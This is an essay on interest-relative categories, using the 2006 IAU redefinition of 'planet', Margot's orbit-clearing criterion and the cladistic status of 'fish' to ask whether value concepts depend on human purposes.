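# Planet, fish and other categories kept for human purposes, and what they suggest about value concepts

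## What it means for a category to depend on human purposes

Philosophers have long disagreed about how far categories such as planet, fish, disease and tool depend on the world and how far they depend on the people who use them. A category is interest-relative when somebody's purposes help determine what belongs in it or help justify its use. Henry Taylor's *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears* (2019) illustrates the idea with a school photographer and a school cook. The photographer groups the children by height, because the shortest have to stand at the front and the tallest at the back. The cook groups the same children into meat-eaters, vegetarians, vegans, children with allergies and children whose religion restricts what they eat. Anita and Polly both eat meat, but Anita is short and Polly is tall, so the cook puts them together and the photographer separates them. It would be odd to ask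 which grouping is the correct one.

Taylor uses the name kind pluralism for situations like this one, in which two or more classifications of the same things disagree about some of the groupings, at least two of them do not deserve rejection, and none is the best overall. On his account, different interests produce the different classifications, and each classification is justified by its usefulness for its own interest. Taylor largely assumes this view and then tests it against hard cases from biology. He does not claim to have shown that it is better than every other account of classification.

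Everyday speech and science sometimes sort the same things. A folk category is a grouping that people use in everyday speech, whether or not science recognizes it. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and so supports explanation and prediction. The chemical elements are the usual example. A predicate is projectible when its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. Philosophers expect predicates for natural kinds to be projectible. For example, someone who has measured the melting point of one sample of pure zinc knows roughly what to expect of the next. Some groupings, such as gold, are both folk categories and natural kinds.

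It is less clear whether a grouping can be both a natural kind and interest-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that follows divisions in nature and not what people want or do. *Natural Kinds Mind Independence and Defeasibility* (2019) objects that many successful scientific classifications do depend on human thought and action, so this definition excludes categories that scientists use successfully. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds*, a review of a 2012 book by the philosopher P. D. Magnus, quotes a definition that avoids the problem by tying each natural kind to a domain of enquiry. A category is a natural kind for a domain if a taxonomy that includes it allows successful prediction and explanation in that domain, and no taxonomy without it would.

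Some philosophers would rather give up the term "natural kind". Brigandt, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about 'natural kinds'*, argues that the label hides the role of human interests and people's responsibility for the social processes on which many kinds rest. Magnus (2023), in *Scurvy and the Ontology of Natural Kinds*, replies that without the label we lose sight of a real difference between categories people can take up or drop as they please and categories they need to make sense of things. That difference matters for what follows, and "natural kind" is a tolerable name for the categories people need.

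### Two tests of a legitimate classification

Taylor gives two tests to show that not every classification is justified, even if usefulness for some interest is enough to justify one. A classification fails if it does not serve the interest that people mean it to serve. It also fails, for a given purpose, if a rival serves that purpose better.

Astrology fails the first test. Astrologers count the Sun and the Moon as planets, and they group the heavenly bodies this way to predict events in people's lives and read their personalities. No grouping of heavenly bodies helps with either task, so astrology fails by its own standard, and a critic need not appeal to astronomy's. Taylor illustrates the second test with cancer. Doctors have usually classified cancers by the organ in which they begin, but some researchers have proposed that a tumour's molecular profile is a better guide to treatment.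 If they are right, doctors should classify cancers by molecular profile when choosing a treatment. Classifying by organ could still be better for other purposes, such as deciding which surgeon sees the patient.

Taylor's tests closely resemble Magnus's two conditions, but they apply to any interest, including getting lunch served. Magnus's conditions concern only success in explanation and prediction.

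How much the tests exclude is open to dispute. *Radical Pluralism, Classificatory Norms and the Legitimacy of Species Classifications* considers a related strategy, which appeals to the shared aims and norms of a discipline to keep a moderate pluralism from becoming radical. It concludes that those aims and norms do bear on whether a classification is legitimate but cannot prevent this. Taylor claims only that his tests remove some of the troublesome cases. His own example shows one weakness. The astrologer fails because the stated aim is prediction, but an astrologer who wanted only to carry on an old tradition of talking about the sky would pass with exactly the same list of planets. The verdict therefore depends on how somebody describes the interest, and people are often vague about why they classify as they do, or have several reasons at once.

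The tests also don't evaluate the interests themselves. Taylor says he wants to see how far he can take his view without ranking some interests above others, and he gets quite far. But the categories an official uses to sort a population in order to persecute part of it might pass both tests. "Legitimate" here means roughly that a category does its job, and does it better than the alternatives. Whether the job is worth doing is a separate question, and the words people use to discuss it, such as "cruel", "unfair" and "harmful", themselves name categories.

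### Four ways an interest can enter

Human interests play different roles in different categories. The division below is a provisional way to sort cases and does not come from the literature.

- Selection: an interest chooses which real grouping gets a name, as when cooks give onions a word of their own although botanists place them in one genus with garlic and leeks.
- Threshold: an interest sets a cut-off on a continuum, as when doctors decide where high blood pressure begins.
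- Function: membership consists in serving a purpose, as it does for ashtrays.
- Response: membership consists in producing a response in somebody, as it does for red things on the view that to be red is to look red to normal observers in ordinary light.

A rough way to tell these kinds of dependence apart is to imagine the human interest gone and ask what is left. If nobody cooked, onions would still differ from garlic, and only the kitchen word would be missing. If nobody practised medicine, blood pressure would still run from low to high, but no point on the scale would have a label. Ashtrays depend more on human interests. If nobody had ever smoked, the same lump of glass could exist, but it would not be an ashtray. Red is harder to place, because philosophers disagree about whether a tomato would still be red if no animal had eyes, even though it would reflect the same light.

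Selection is the mildest of the four, and it extends well into science. The abstract *Pluralism about Kinds and the Role of Non-Epistemic Values (2022)* argues that there are more real kinds than anyone will ever have the resources to study. On this account, scientists identify the kinds through evidence and reasoning, and other values can help them decide which to study. Even chemistry may offer an example. In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall cites the philosopher Robin Hendry's suggestion that chemists might have classified the elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number if the speed of reactions had mattered more to them early on. Both groupings were real, but what early chemists wanted to explain had some influence on which one became the periodic table.

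People can care about a category because it is useful without defining it by its usefulness. The philosopher David Ludwig (2017) illustrates this in *Letting go of "Natural Kind"* with an example about mushrooms. Suppose that every bolete (a type of mushroom with pores under the cap) in some region is edible, and that the local people care about boletes for that reason. If an inedible bolete arrives from elsewhere, it is still a bolete, but it is not an edible mushroom. Edibility explains the interest in both categories, but it determines membership only in "edible mushroom".

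Actual categories often mix the four, and some fit none of them well. Ludwig retells the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer's account of the Kalam, a people of the New Guinea Highlands, whose word *yakt* covers the birds except the cassowary, a large flightless bird. Part of the explanation is that the cassowary lives on the ground and has heavy leg bones rather like a human's, but Bulmer thought this was not enough. The Kalam treat killing a cassowary much as they treat killing a person. The hunters must not shed its blood while it lives, and afterwards they are in a ritually dangerous state and must keep away from important crops for a month. A social relationship therefore helps to draw the boundary, alongside anatomy, and it would be a stretch to call that relationship a purpose the category serves.

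### Why interest-relative does not mean arbitrary

A category can be interest-relative, meaning that it depends on human interests, without being arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of both kinds. A group made up of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar is arbitrary. Culinary vegetables and altars are not natural groupings, since they reflect human interests, but they are not arbitrary either. People have reasons to group things in these ways, and they can get the grouping wrong.

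A category that depends on human purposes can still be wrong, because the purpose determines only what the category is for, and the facts determine which grouping serves it. A cook who decides to feed a group of children, for example, has no say in which of them are allergic to nuts. If the cook sorted them by height, the classification would soon prove to be a bad one, and no change of attitude or vocabulary would help.

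Ludwig describes research on soil names among Maya farmers in Yucatán, Mexico. The farmers distinguish *Ch'och'ol*, on which they plant the traditional rotation of corn, beans and pumpkin, from *Chichlu'um*, which they use mainly for chilli and sweet potatoes. The international reference system for soils groups the two together. The distinction matters to the farmers because of what they grow, and farmers with other crops might have no use for it. But they tell the soils apart by colour, gravel, hardness, depth and drainage, and those features help predict which crops will do well. Ludwig argues that a category can be contingent, meaning that people with other concerns would not have drawn it, without being arbitrary.

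Magnus makes a similar point with scurvy, the disease caused by a lack of vitamin C. "Vitamin" is a relational notion. Ascorbic acid counts as a vitamin because some animals, such as primates, guinea pigs and fruit-eating bats, have to eat it, though most animals that need it make their own. If the same molecule formed near a lifeless star, an astrophysicist would have no reason to class it as a vitamin. So the category belongs to the study of nutrition, which people pursue because they care about health. Yet scurvy would occur, and some foods would prevent it, whether or not anybody cared.

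The history of the disease also shows the harm a slightly wrong category can do. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve men, two men to each, and the pair who received oranges and lemons did best. The British navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795. In 1860 it switched to West Indian limes to save money. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and the navy's methods of preparing and storing the juice removed most of it. The mistake went unnoticed for decades because ships had become faster and carried fresher food. Then, in the early twentieth century, Robert Falcon Scott's Antarctic expeditions suffered badly from scurvy, at a time when most doctors blamed a poison in spoiled food. "Citrus" had been a good enough grouping for Lind's oranges and lemons, but it was the wrong one for preventing scurvy. There was a right one for that purpose, though nobody had found it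 yet.

Categories that depend more heavily on society can also turn out to be empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher Ian Hacking's comparison of child abuse with satanic ritual abuse. People developed both ideas at particular times, and the idea of child abuse goes back to discussions among paediatricians in Denver in 1961. Investigators found real cases of child abuse, but after an exhaustive investigation of reports of satanic ritual abuse in Britain in the 1990s, an independent commission concluded that the evidence supported none of the charges. The comparison is relevant to value concepts because "abuse" condemns as well as describes, and investigators could still discover that one of the two categories was empty.

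A purpose may not settle every question about how to classify things. The photographer's purpose makes height relevant and diet irrelevant, but it may not determine whether there should be three rows or four. Two classifications may serve a purpose equally well. Or one may serve more purposes while the other serves more important ones, in which case Taylor would say there is no fact about which to prefer. Where purposes leave the choice open in these ways, it is a matter of convention.

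### Two questions about value concepts

Interest-relativity also comes in degrees. Franklin-Hall identifies natural kinds with "categorical bottlenecks", which are categories that serve us and would also serve agents with a wide range of other aims and abilities. Many different purposes lead to the same category. Ludwig illustrates the idea with a child in rural Costa Rica who learns about jaguars as a danger and a biologist who studies how the cat family evolved. Both need the category *jaguar*. The category *altar* is more interest-relative, because an agent with no interest in religion, its own or anyone else's, would have little use for it. Franklin-Hall also asks what the natural kinds would have been if humans had turned out different and everything else in the universe had stayed the same. The same question applies to categories that nobody has thought of as natural kinds.

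Value concepts are concepts that people use to evaluate things, such as good, fair, cruel and harmful. The histories of planet, fish, species, disease, colour and artifacts are relevant to whether value concepts persist only because of human interests, and whether an AI without those interests would keep them. This is because in each case people have had to decide whether to keep a category after learning more about the things it covers.

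The answers depend on how human interests enter. If cruelty were like an onion, a grouping that exists anyway and that people named because it mattered to them, an agent that didn't share their concern could still find it and might have other reasons to track it. If cruelty were like an ashtray or like red, there might be nothing to find without the people whose purposes or responses are involved. The answers also depend on what it means to keep a concept. An agent might represent the concept of cruelty, so that it can tell which acts people call cruel. It might reason with the concept, for instance to predict what will make people angry. Or it might be motivated by the concept, so that it treats an act's cruelty as a reason not to do it. Humans can also do the first two without the third. An anthropologist can learn a community's taboos well enough to predict what will cause a scandal and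 still feel no reluctance about breaking them.

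## Planet: the 2006 vote and the dispute since

People have used the word "planet" since antiquity, but what it covers has changed several times. It comes from the Greek for "wanderer", and the early Greeks applied it to the lights that moved against the fixed stars, including the Sun and the Moon. In the usual telling, Copernicus removed those two and added Earth when he put the Sun at the centre, because a planet was now a body that travels round the Sun.

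Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres in 1801, and astronomers counted it as a planet until they found many similar bodies on similar orbits and began to call them all asteroids. In their essay *Planetesimals to Brown Dwarfs*, from shortly before the 2006 vote, Basri and Brown write that Ceres lost its status as a planet because of its size and "mostly because of the company it kept".

Pluto also lost its status as a planet, but more slowly. When Clyde Tombaugh discovered it in 1930, astronomers thought it might be as big as Mars, but later estimates put its size between those of Mercury and Ceres. In the 1990s they began to find other icy bodies beyond Neptune, in the region now called the Kuiper Belt, and many of these had orbits like Pluto's. In 2005 a team that included Brown announced Eris, which is heavier than Pluto, so it was hard to justify counting Pluto as a planet but not Eris.

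### The vote in Prague

The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which approves the names of objects in the sky, had a practical reason to decide whether Eris was a planet. According to *Moons Are Planets* (Metzger, Grundy and colleagues, 2021), the IAU's naming procedure for small bodies did not cover planets, so its officers thought they could not name Eris until they had classified it. Metzger and colleagues think the officers should have changed the procedure instead. Zoologists, for example, name animals under rules that deliberately leave questions of rank open.

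A working group that began in 2004 failed to agree. Early in 2006 the IAU appointed a second committee, which included historians, writers and educators, and told it to keep its discussions secret. A few days after the vote, *If Pluto's Not a Planet, Is Ketchup a Vegetable* (Dorf, 2006) outlined the committee's draft, which counted as a planet any object that orbits the Sun and has enough gravity to make itself round. That definition kept Pluto and added Ceres, Eris and Pluto's large companion Charon, for a total of twelve planets. Members first saw the draft after the General Assembly had opened in Prague, and they had less than two weeks to debate and rewrite it.

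On 24 August 2006 they adopted a different definition. A planet is a celestial body that

- orbits the Sun,
- has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and
- "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

The resolution defines a "dwarf planet" as a round body that orbits the Sun, has not cleared its neighbourhood and is not a satellite. Dwarf planets do not count as planets under this definition, which leaves eight planets. A separate resolution made Pluto the prototype of a new class of dwarf planets beyond Neptune. According to Down To Earth's *20 years of being an outcast* (2026), the Pluto resolution passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. People often misquote these figures as the vote on the definition of a planet.

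Critics have objected to the procedure almost as much as to the result. Sarma, Baruah and Sarma (2008), in *IAU Planet Definition*, note that 424 of the assembly's 2,412 participants voted. The IAU had about 9,000 members, so fewer than one in twenty took part. Metzger and colleagues add that the IAU's bye-laws required six months' notice of scientific motions. These facts weaken the claim that astronomers as a body chose the definition, though they don't show that it is a bad one.

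The definition's wording is a more serious problem. It doesn't specify how round "nearly round" is, and Mercury's shape departs slightly from the one its gravity and rotation should produce. If a body must empty its neighbourhood to have "cleared" it, there are no planets. Jupiter shares its orbit with at least 100,000 asteroids, and thousands more pass near Earth's orbit.

### How much mass it takes to clear an orbit

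Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, proposed replacing "has cleared" with "is massive enough to clear". The calculation considers a small body on an orbit close to the planet's. The planet's gravity kicks the body repeatedly, sometimes adding orbital energy and sometimes removing it, so the body's energy drifts in a random walk. The typical kick is proportional to the planet's mass divided by the star's. The number of steps a random walk needs to drift a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so a planet whose kicks are half as strong needs four times as many orbits to produce the same change.

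Margot then argues that the change only has to be large enough to move the small body out of the planet's feeding zone, which extends about 3.5 Hill radii from the planet's orbit. The IAU's definition doesn't require ejecting it from the system. (The Hill radius is roughly the distance within which a planet's gravity dominates the star's.) Multiplying the number of orbits this takes by the length of each gives the clearing time, which is about a million years for Earth. A body passes Margot's test if its clearing time is shorter than the time its star spends steadily burning hydrogen, about ten billion years for the Sun.

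Rearranged to give a minimum mass, the criterion is

m ≥ 0.0012 × S^(5/2) × a^(9/8)

where m is the body's mass in Earth masses, S is the star's mass in solar masses and a is the distance from the star in astronomical units (au), one au being Earth's average distance from the Sun. Distance enters because outer bodies take longer to go round, and so deliver fewer kicks in the time available.

For Earth, S and a are both 1, so the threshold is 0.0012 Earth masses, and Earth's mass is about 800 times that. Pluto's average distance is about 39.5 au, which is about 62 when raised to the power 9/8, so its threshold is 0.0012 × 62, or about 0.075 Earth masses. Pluto's mass is 0.0022 Earth masses, about 1/35 of its threshold.

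The table shows each body's mass as a multiple of the mass it needs, so anything above 1 passes. The third column gives Margot's values, and the last column applies the same formula at Pluto's distance from the Sun.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Multiple of the threshold on its own orbit | Multiple at Pluto's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 810 | 13 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 54 | 1.4 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 130 | 0.7 |
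| Pluto | 0.0022 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets on Margot's measure of whether a body can clear its orbit. Ceres has the highest score of the other bodies, at 0.04, which is less than a thousandth of Mars's. This gap matters because Margot had to make some choices, such as how wide a zone a body must clear and how long to allow. Allowing only a tenth of the star's lifetime would raise the threshold about sixfold, but every known body would stay on the same side of it. Moving the threshold for high blood pressure, by contrast, would reclassify many patients, because many have readings close to wherever doctors put it.

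### Earth at Pluto's distance

By Margot's formula, Earth would still be a planet if it orbited where Pluto does, though critics of the IAU definition often object that it would not. *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (Jagadeesh, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) raises a version of this objection, asking whether Earth would still qualify beyond Neptune, where the larger planet would dominate it. Earth has about 13 times the mass the formula requires at Pluto's distance, and it would still qualify out to a little under 400 au, ten times farther away.

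Other criteria give different answers. Margot adapted the formula from the astronomer Scott Tremaine's earlier work on which planets could throw comets out to very great distances, which takes much more energy than moving them out of the way. To meet Tremaine's condition at Pluto's distance, a planet would need about five Earth masses if it had ten billion years, or about seven if it had only the Solar System's present age. Earth would fail there, but Mars would also fail on its present orbit, which suggests that ejection is the wrong test for making sense of the IAU's list.

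A third group of criteria compares a body with its neighbours. Steven Soter's criterion requires the body to have 100 times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, and Giovanni Valsecchi's requires 1,000 times the mass of whatever comes near or crosses its path. Whether a displaced Earth would pass such tests depends on what else is near its new orbit. If it took over Pluto's actual orbit, which crosses Neptune's, it would presumably fail Valsecchi's test, because Neptune is 17 times heavier than Earth.

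The objection therefore fails as people usually put it, but a body's status under Margot's test does depend on where it is. Mercury would fail at Pluto's distance, and Pluto would pass at Earth's, where the threshold is only 0.0012 Earth masses. Margot accepts this and compares the distinction between magma and lava, which are the same rock below ground and above it. Whether this is a defect depends on what the word "planet" is for. A category that reflects location is useful for studying how planetary systems settle down, but may be of little use for studying volcanoes.

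Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, scored the 18 heaviest bodies in the Solar System that are not satellites by their ability to clear their orbits, then ran algorithms that group items without predefined categories. The algorithms put the eight planets in one group and everything else in the other. Grouping the same 18 by mass alone also separated the eight from the rest, though dividing them into three groups (giant planets, rocky planets and others) worked equally well.

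Margot and colleagues call this a dispassionate procedure, and it does show that nobody engineered the gap to exclude Pluto. But somebody chose which properties to give the algorithms. Sorting 35 bodies by orbit size separated satellites from bodies that orbit the Sun, as expected, because a moon's orbit round its planet is small. A geologist might have supplied data on internal layering, volcanism or atmospheres and obtained quite different groups.

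### Round worlds, moons included

The main rival definition ignores orbits, or gives them much less importance. In 2002 Alan Stern and Harold Levison proposed defining a planetary body as one too small ever to sustain nuclear fusion but large enough for gravity to determine its shape. They kept the word "planet" for planetary bodies bound to a star. Metzger and colleagues, who include Stern, drop that restriction and count large moons as planets too. They justify the category by geological complexity.

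The case for this is strongest for the worlds that spacecraft have visited. In 2015 NASA's New Horizons mission, led by Stern, found nitrogen glaciers, ice mountains more than 3,000 metres high and layers of haze on Pluto. Planetary scientists study such features with the same methods whether the world orbits the Sun or Saturn. Russell (2025), in *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites*, counts 16 moons massive enough to be round. Seven of them are larger than Pluto, and two, Ganymede and Titan, are wider than Mercury.

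Roundness also has practical problems. Ice is weaker than rock, so icy bodies become round at smaller sizes than rocky ones. Saturn's icy moon Mimas is nearly round at about 400 kilometres across, while the rocky asteroid Vesta, at over 500, is not. Astronomers can't see the shapes of planets around other stars, and they are unsure about the shapes of some bodies in the Kuiper Belt, so in practice the definition would have to rely on mass. Russell proposes a minimum of 5 × 10^20 kilograms, above which every body in the sample is round whatever it is made of.

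Margot and colleagues also dispute the geological argument on geological grounds. Among Jupiter's moons, Io has active volcanoes and Europa has distinctive curved cracks in its ice. Neither would have these features if it orbited the Sun instead of Jupiter, so a category that ignores what a body orbits leaves out part of the explanation of its geology. This is a good point about Io, but it doesn't seem to settle much, because geologists can group Io with Mercury for some purposes and still note that Jupiter's tides heat it.

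The best-known objection is that the definition lets in too much. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*, says it would add more than 100 planets. On the vote's twentieth anniversary, Brown wrote that if Pluto is a planet, consistency requires that the Moon and many other bodies be planets too. This is a problem for anyone who wants to restore the old list of nine, since no physical property picks out exactly those nine. Metzger and colleagues accept the conclusion and state it in their title. They need only deny that a long list is a defect, and biologists do manage with far longer ones.

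### Did the short list come from astrology?

Metzger and colleagues also argue from history, drawing on a five-year study of the astronomical literature. According to them, the astronomers of the Copernican Revolution classed moons as planets because telescopes had shown that both were worlds with features like Earth's. About two centuries later, when the public came to accept that Earth orbits the Sun, people wanted to keep some older ideas, including the assumptions of astrology and the belief that the heavens have a purpose. An orderly system of a few important planets suited them. On this account, the narrower category, limited to bodies that orbit the Sun directly, was a folk category.

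According to this argument, astronomers kept teaching that moons were planets until the 1920s. They adopted the public's version of the category between roughly 1910 and 1955, when few of them were interested in planets. Scientists returned to calling large moons planets once spacecraft began sending back data in the 1960s, but by 2006 most astronomers had forgotten that their profession had once counted moons as planets.

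This contradicts Basri and Brown, who say that the requirement to orbit the Sun has been in place for about four centuries. The accounts also differ on Ceres. Basri and Brown say it lost its planet status within a few years, while Metzger and colleagues say that astronomers still considered asteroids planets in 1930. The two sides may partly be counting different things, since a writer can call asteroids "minor planets" and still leave them off a list of planets for schoolchildren. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute, since Stern led the mission to Pluto and Brown is known as the "Pluto killer".

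Even if Metzger and colleagues are right about the history, the short list could still be useful to science. A grouping with a bad origin can turn out to pick out a real difference, and the eight planets do stand apart in their ability to clear their orbits. The history is a bigger problem for the argument that the short list should be kept because it is traditional. Basri and Brown wrote that a good definition needs "cultural support", meaning that it shouldn't violate strong, widely shared preconceptions. Brown had earlier proposed that the Solar System's planets should be the historical nine plus anything newly found that was bigger than the smallest of them, a rule that would have kept Pluto and admitted Eris. If the preconceptions come from astrology, scientists have less reason to defer to them.

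### One word and more than one category

Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from the episode. Murzi (2007), in *Changes in a scientific concept*, concludes that "planet", as the IAU defines it, is not a natural kind. One simple argument for this, which may not be Murzi's, is that the definition mentions the Sun by name and so doesn't cover objects orbiting other stars, while scientists don't expect a real grouping in nature to be limited to one planetary system. Margot's version avoids this problem because it applies to any star.

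Brusse, in *Planets, pluralism, and conceptual lineage*, treats the 2006 change as one of the more mundane kinds of conceptual change. Brusse finds it more interesting that a single term had concealed two or more distinct concepts, each with its own scientific use. This fits the evidence well. The bodies that dominate their orbits form a real group, and so do the bodies that gravity has made round. Magnus's book ties a natural kind to a domain of enquiry. By that test, the first group has a claim to be a natural kind for studying how planetary systems form, and the second for studying how worlds work inside. Before 2006, astronomers and geologists could use the same word without noticing the difference, because few cases forced them to choose. Metzger and colleagues cite Lisa Messeri's suggestion that this vagueness had been useful because it let researchers in different fields talk to one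 another without a precise definition.

So the vote only decided which of the existing groups would get an old and famous word, which is a case of what the previous section called selection. Still, the choice has some effect. Basri and Brown admit that a discovery gets more attention if the object counts as a planet, and Metzger and colleagues argue that classifications steer scientists towards some hypotheses and away from others. Margot and colleagues reply that a body's class does not measure its scientific importance, and that some of the best places to study planetary processes are small bodies. Both sides could be right if a label has little effect on experts who know Pluto well and more on the students and funders who don't.

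### Other stars, and the 2026 campaign for Pluto

Taken literally, the 2006 definition excludes every planet outside the Solar System, though astronomers now know of thousands. An IAU commission issued a working definition for these in 2018. It sets an upper limit of about 13 Jupiter masses, above which an object can fuse deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen), and requires the object to have less than about 1/25 the mass of the body it orbits. The lower limit is the same as in the Solar System, which the IAU never put into numbers.

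The 1/25 rule has awkward results. A planet of more than four Jupiter masses would not count if its star were small enough, though the same object would count around the Sun. Objects without a star don't count either, even if they formed around one and were thrown out. Jagadeesh and colleagues propose a definition that covers spherical objects between 0.02 Earth masses and 13 Jupiter masses, whether or not they orbit a star, if they fit a particular relation between mass, radius and internal distribution of mass. Pluto is still excluded, because its mass is about a ninth of the minimum. But Jagadeesh and colleagues set that minimum partly by using Mercury, the smallest accepted planet, as a reference point, so Pluto's exclusion depends partly on the existing list of planets.

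Margot and colleagues have revised their formula to cover more kinds of system. They now allow every body the same ten billion years, whatever it orbits, which changes the exponent on the star's mass from 5/2 to 5/8 and leaves the Solar System's figures unchanged. All of the 5,443 known exoplanets they checked pass easily, with the lowest scoring about 85 times the threshold. This may be partly because large planets close to their stars are the easiest to find. They also offer a simpler definition that does not depend on distance. Under it, a planet orbits a star, a brown dwarf (an object between a planet and a star in mass) or a stellar remnant, and has a mass between 10^23 kilograms and 13 Jupiter masses.

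The public argument in 2026 has mostly been about Pluto. On 28 April Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, told a Senate hearing on proposed cuts to the agency's budget that he was "very much in the camp of 'make Pluto a planet again'". He added that NASA was working on papers to take the question back to the scientific community, according to Scientific American's *NASA chief Jared Isaacman hints at campaign to make Pluto a planet*. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas had prompted him by bringing up Tombaugh, who came from Burdett in that state, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Elon Musk has asked President Trump to restore Pluto's status as a planet by executive order.

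Some people's reasons for wanting Pluto to count as a planet have little to do with dynamics or geology. Pluto is the only one of the traditional nine that an American discovered, and many people like it. Science News' *The definition of planet is still a sore point* quotes the writer Dava Sobel, who thought that children identify with its smallness. These are good reasons to keep a list of nine in a museum or a song, but they don't give an astronomer reason to expect the nine to have anything in common that Eris lacks. An executive order could presumably change what American agencies print, but it wouldn't change the fact that Eris is heavier than Pluto.

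Scientists who want Pluto to be a planet again usually want other bodies to count as planets too. Paul Byrne, a planetary scientist interviewed in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (Cooper, 2026), would call Pluto, Ceres, Eris, Makemake, Haumea, Sedna and Quaoar planets. He accepts that the argument is partly about words.

In 2026 the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile found an icy body, provisionally named 2026 ED138, about 46 au from the Sun. NDTV's *Pluto's Demotion Revisited* (2026) puts its width between 600 and 1,500 kilometres. Russell's sample suggests that bodies are reliably round above a width of about 900 kilometres, so nobody can yet say whether this one is a planet on a geophysical definition. Margot's criterion already rules it out, because it is smaller than Pluto and farther from the Sun, and Pluto fails.

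Margot and Gladman submitted a resolution with a quantitative definition of a planet to the IAU before its 2024 assembly, but by March 2024 it appeared the IAU would not put it to a vote. The next assembly is in 2027. Members can now vote electronically, so the decision on a new definition would not have to be left to those present on the last day.

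## Fish: a group that evolutionary classification does not recognise

Astronomers have argued over "planet" because many of them want to keep it as a scientific term. Biologists mostly use "fish" the way everyone else does, as a handy word for salmon, sharks and the like. Few of them now treat it as a formal group, because most biologists classify living things by descent.

### Why fish are not a clade

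The basic unit of classification by descent, or cladistics, is the clade, which consists of an ancestor and all of its descendants. A short note in the journal Inference explains the idea with mammals. Having hair and making milk help us recognize people as mammals, but on this approach people are mammals because they descend from the most recent common ancestor of all mammals. If a mammal's descendants lost their hair, they would still be mammals.

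The diagram shows how four animals are related. Time runs from left to right, and each letter marks an ancestral population that split in two.

```
A ──┬───────────────── shark
    │
    └── B ──┬───────── tuna
            │
            └── C ──┬─ lungfish
                    │
                    └─ human
```

In the tree in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference*, sharks and rays branch off first, followed by the ray-finned fishes, the large group that includes tuna. Lungfish, which have lungs as well as gills, belong to the branch that also led to land animals.

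The smallest clade that contains a given set of animals consists of their most recent common ancestor and all its descendants. For the tuna and the lungfish, that ancestor is B, whose descendants include humans. If we add the shark, the ancestor is A, and the clade contains everything in the diagram. So any clade that includes all three fish also includes us. The lungfish is more closely related to a human than to a tuna, because the most recent ancestor it shares with humans, C, lived more recently than B.

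The human in the diagram stands for all the tetrapods, which are the amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Fish, in the ordinary sense, are a clade without its tetrapods. Biologists call such a group paraphyletic, meaning that it contains an ancestor and some, but not all, of its descendants. Reptiles without birds and monkeys without apes are also paraphyletic. Whales are mammals, so they belong on the human branch. A group containing fish and whales but no other mammals would combine two separate parts of the tree, and biologists call such a group polyphyletic.

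One response is to extend the word "fish" to the whole clade. In an exchange of letters, Brower and Weinstein agree that formal groups should be clades, and Weinstein adds that children who learn in school that they, bats and whales are all fish will understand evolution better. Another letter to Inference replies that a teacher who says a whale is not a fish isn't wrong, but is using an older definition that every student understands. Extending the word would also make it nearly a synonym for "vertebrate".

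### Dupré on how whales stopped being fish

In his essay *Are Whales Fish?*, first published in 1999, the philosopher John Dupré argues that science and ordinary language classify living things largely independently, and that "fish" belongs to ordinary language. He finds problems with the usual attempt at a scientific definition, a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills. Some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water. One lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills, and Dupré doubts that it would stop being a fish if they disappeared altogether. The definition also groups jawless fishes such as lampreys with sharks and bony fishes, and he sees little biological reason for a category containing just those groups.

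Dupré concludes that calling "all fish have gills" a scientific fact is a kind of mistake. The statement may well be true, but biologists have no theory or findings about fish as a group. "Mammal" is different, because people took that word from science and biologists determine what it covers. On this view, the discovery that whales are mammals has no bearing on whether they are fish. We could have taught children that whales are mammalian fish, and they would still have learned that whales are warm-blooded and suckle their young. Dupré finds the same confusion in the claim that Australia's marsupial mice are not really mice. They are only distantly related to other mice, but "mouse" is a much older word than "marsupial".

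On this account, whales really were once fish. English speakers called the whale and the sturgeon the royal fish, and Taylor notes that the naturalist Carl Linnaeus still classed whales as fish in 1756. Dupré suggests that whales stopped being fish because people learned more about them and drew the wrong conclusion, though he offers this for want of a better explanation and has not studied the history. He also considers a moral explanation, since many people who eat tuna would be outraged to be offered whale, but he thinks whales stopped being fish long before anyone minded eating them.

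Dupré once argued that whales were therefore still fish. He later changed his mind because almost all educated speakers now refuse to call them fish, which he considers decisive. On this view, people changed their usage for a bad reason, but they are now right that whales are not fish. These claims are consistent. If a country switched to driving on the left because of a false rumour about safety, driving on the right there would still be wrong after the switch.

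### Taylor's case against the category

Taylor agrees that fish are not a biological category but thinks Dupré gives the wrong reason. Biologists no longer expect the members of a group to share a set of defining traits, so the lack of a good definition doesn't count against a category. Taylor instead judges a category by his two tests, whether it serves an interest and whether some rival category serves that interest better.

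The competing categories in this case are clades. Suppose a biologist wants to trace how the mammalian forelimb evolved. A group that left out bats would miss the wing. Fish would similarly be a poor choice for this kind of work because the category leaves out the descendants whose fins became legs. Taylor also considers whether shared ancestry might keep the members of a group similar, but tetrapods inherited the same genetic constraints from the same ancestor. Fish also don't all face similar evolutionary pressures, since a reef fish and a deep-sea shark have different predators and prey.

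Taylor admits that he hasn't ruled out a biological use for the category. For example, a physiologist who studies how vertebrates get oxygen from water needs a group that includes sharks and tuna but not people, and any clade that includes sharks and tuna also includes people. Taylor could reply that "vertebrates with gills" serves this purpose better than "fish", because it also includes tadpoles.

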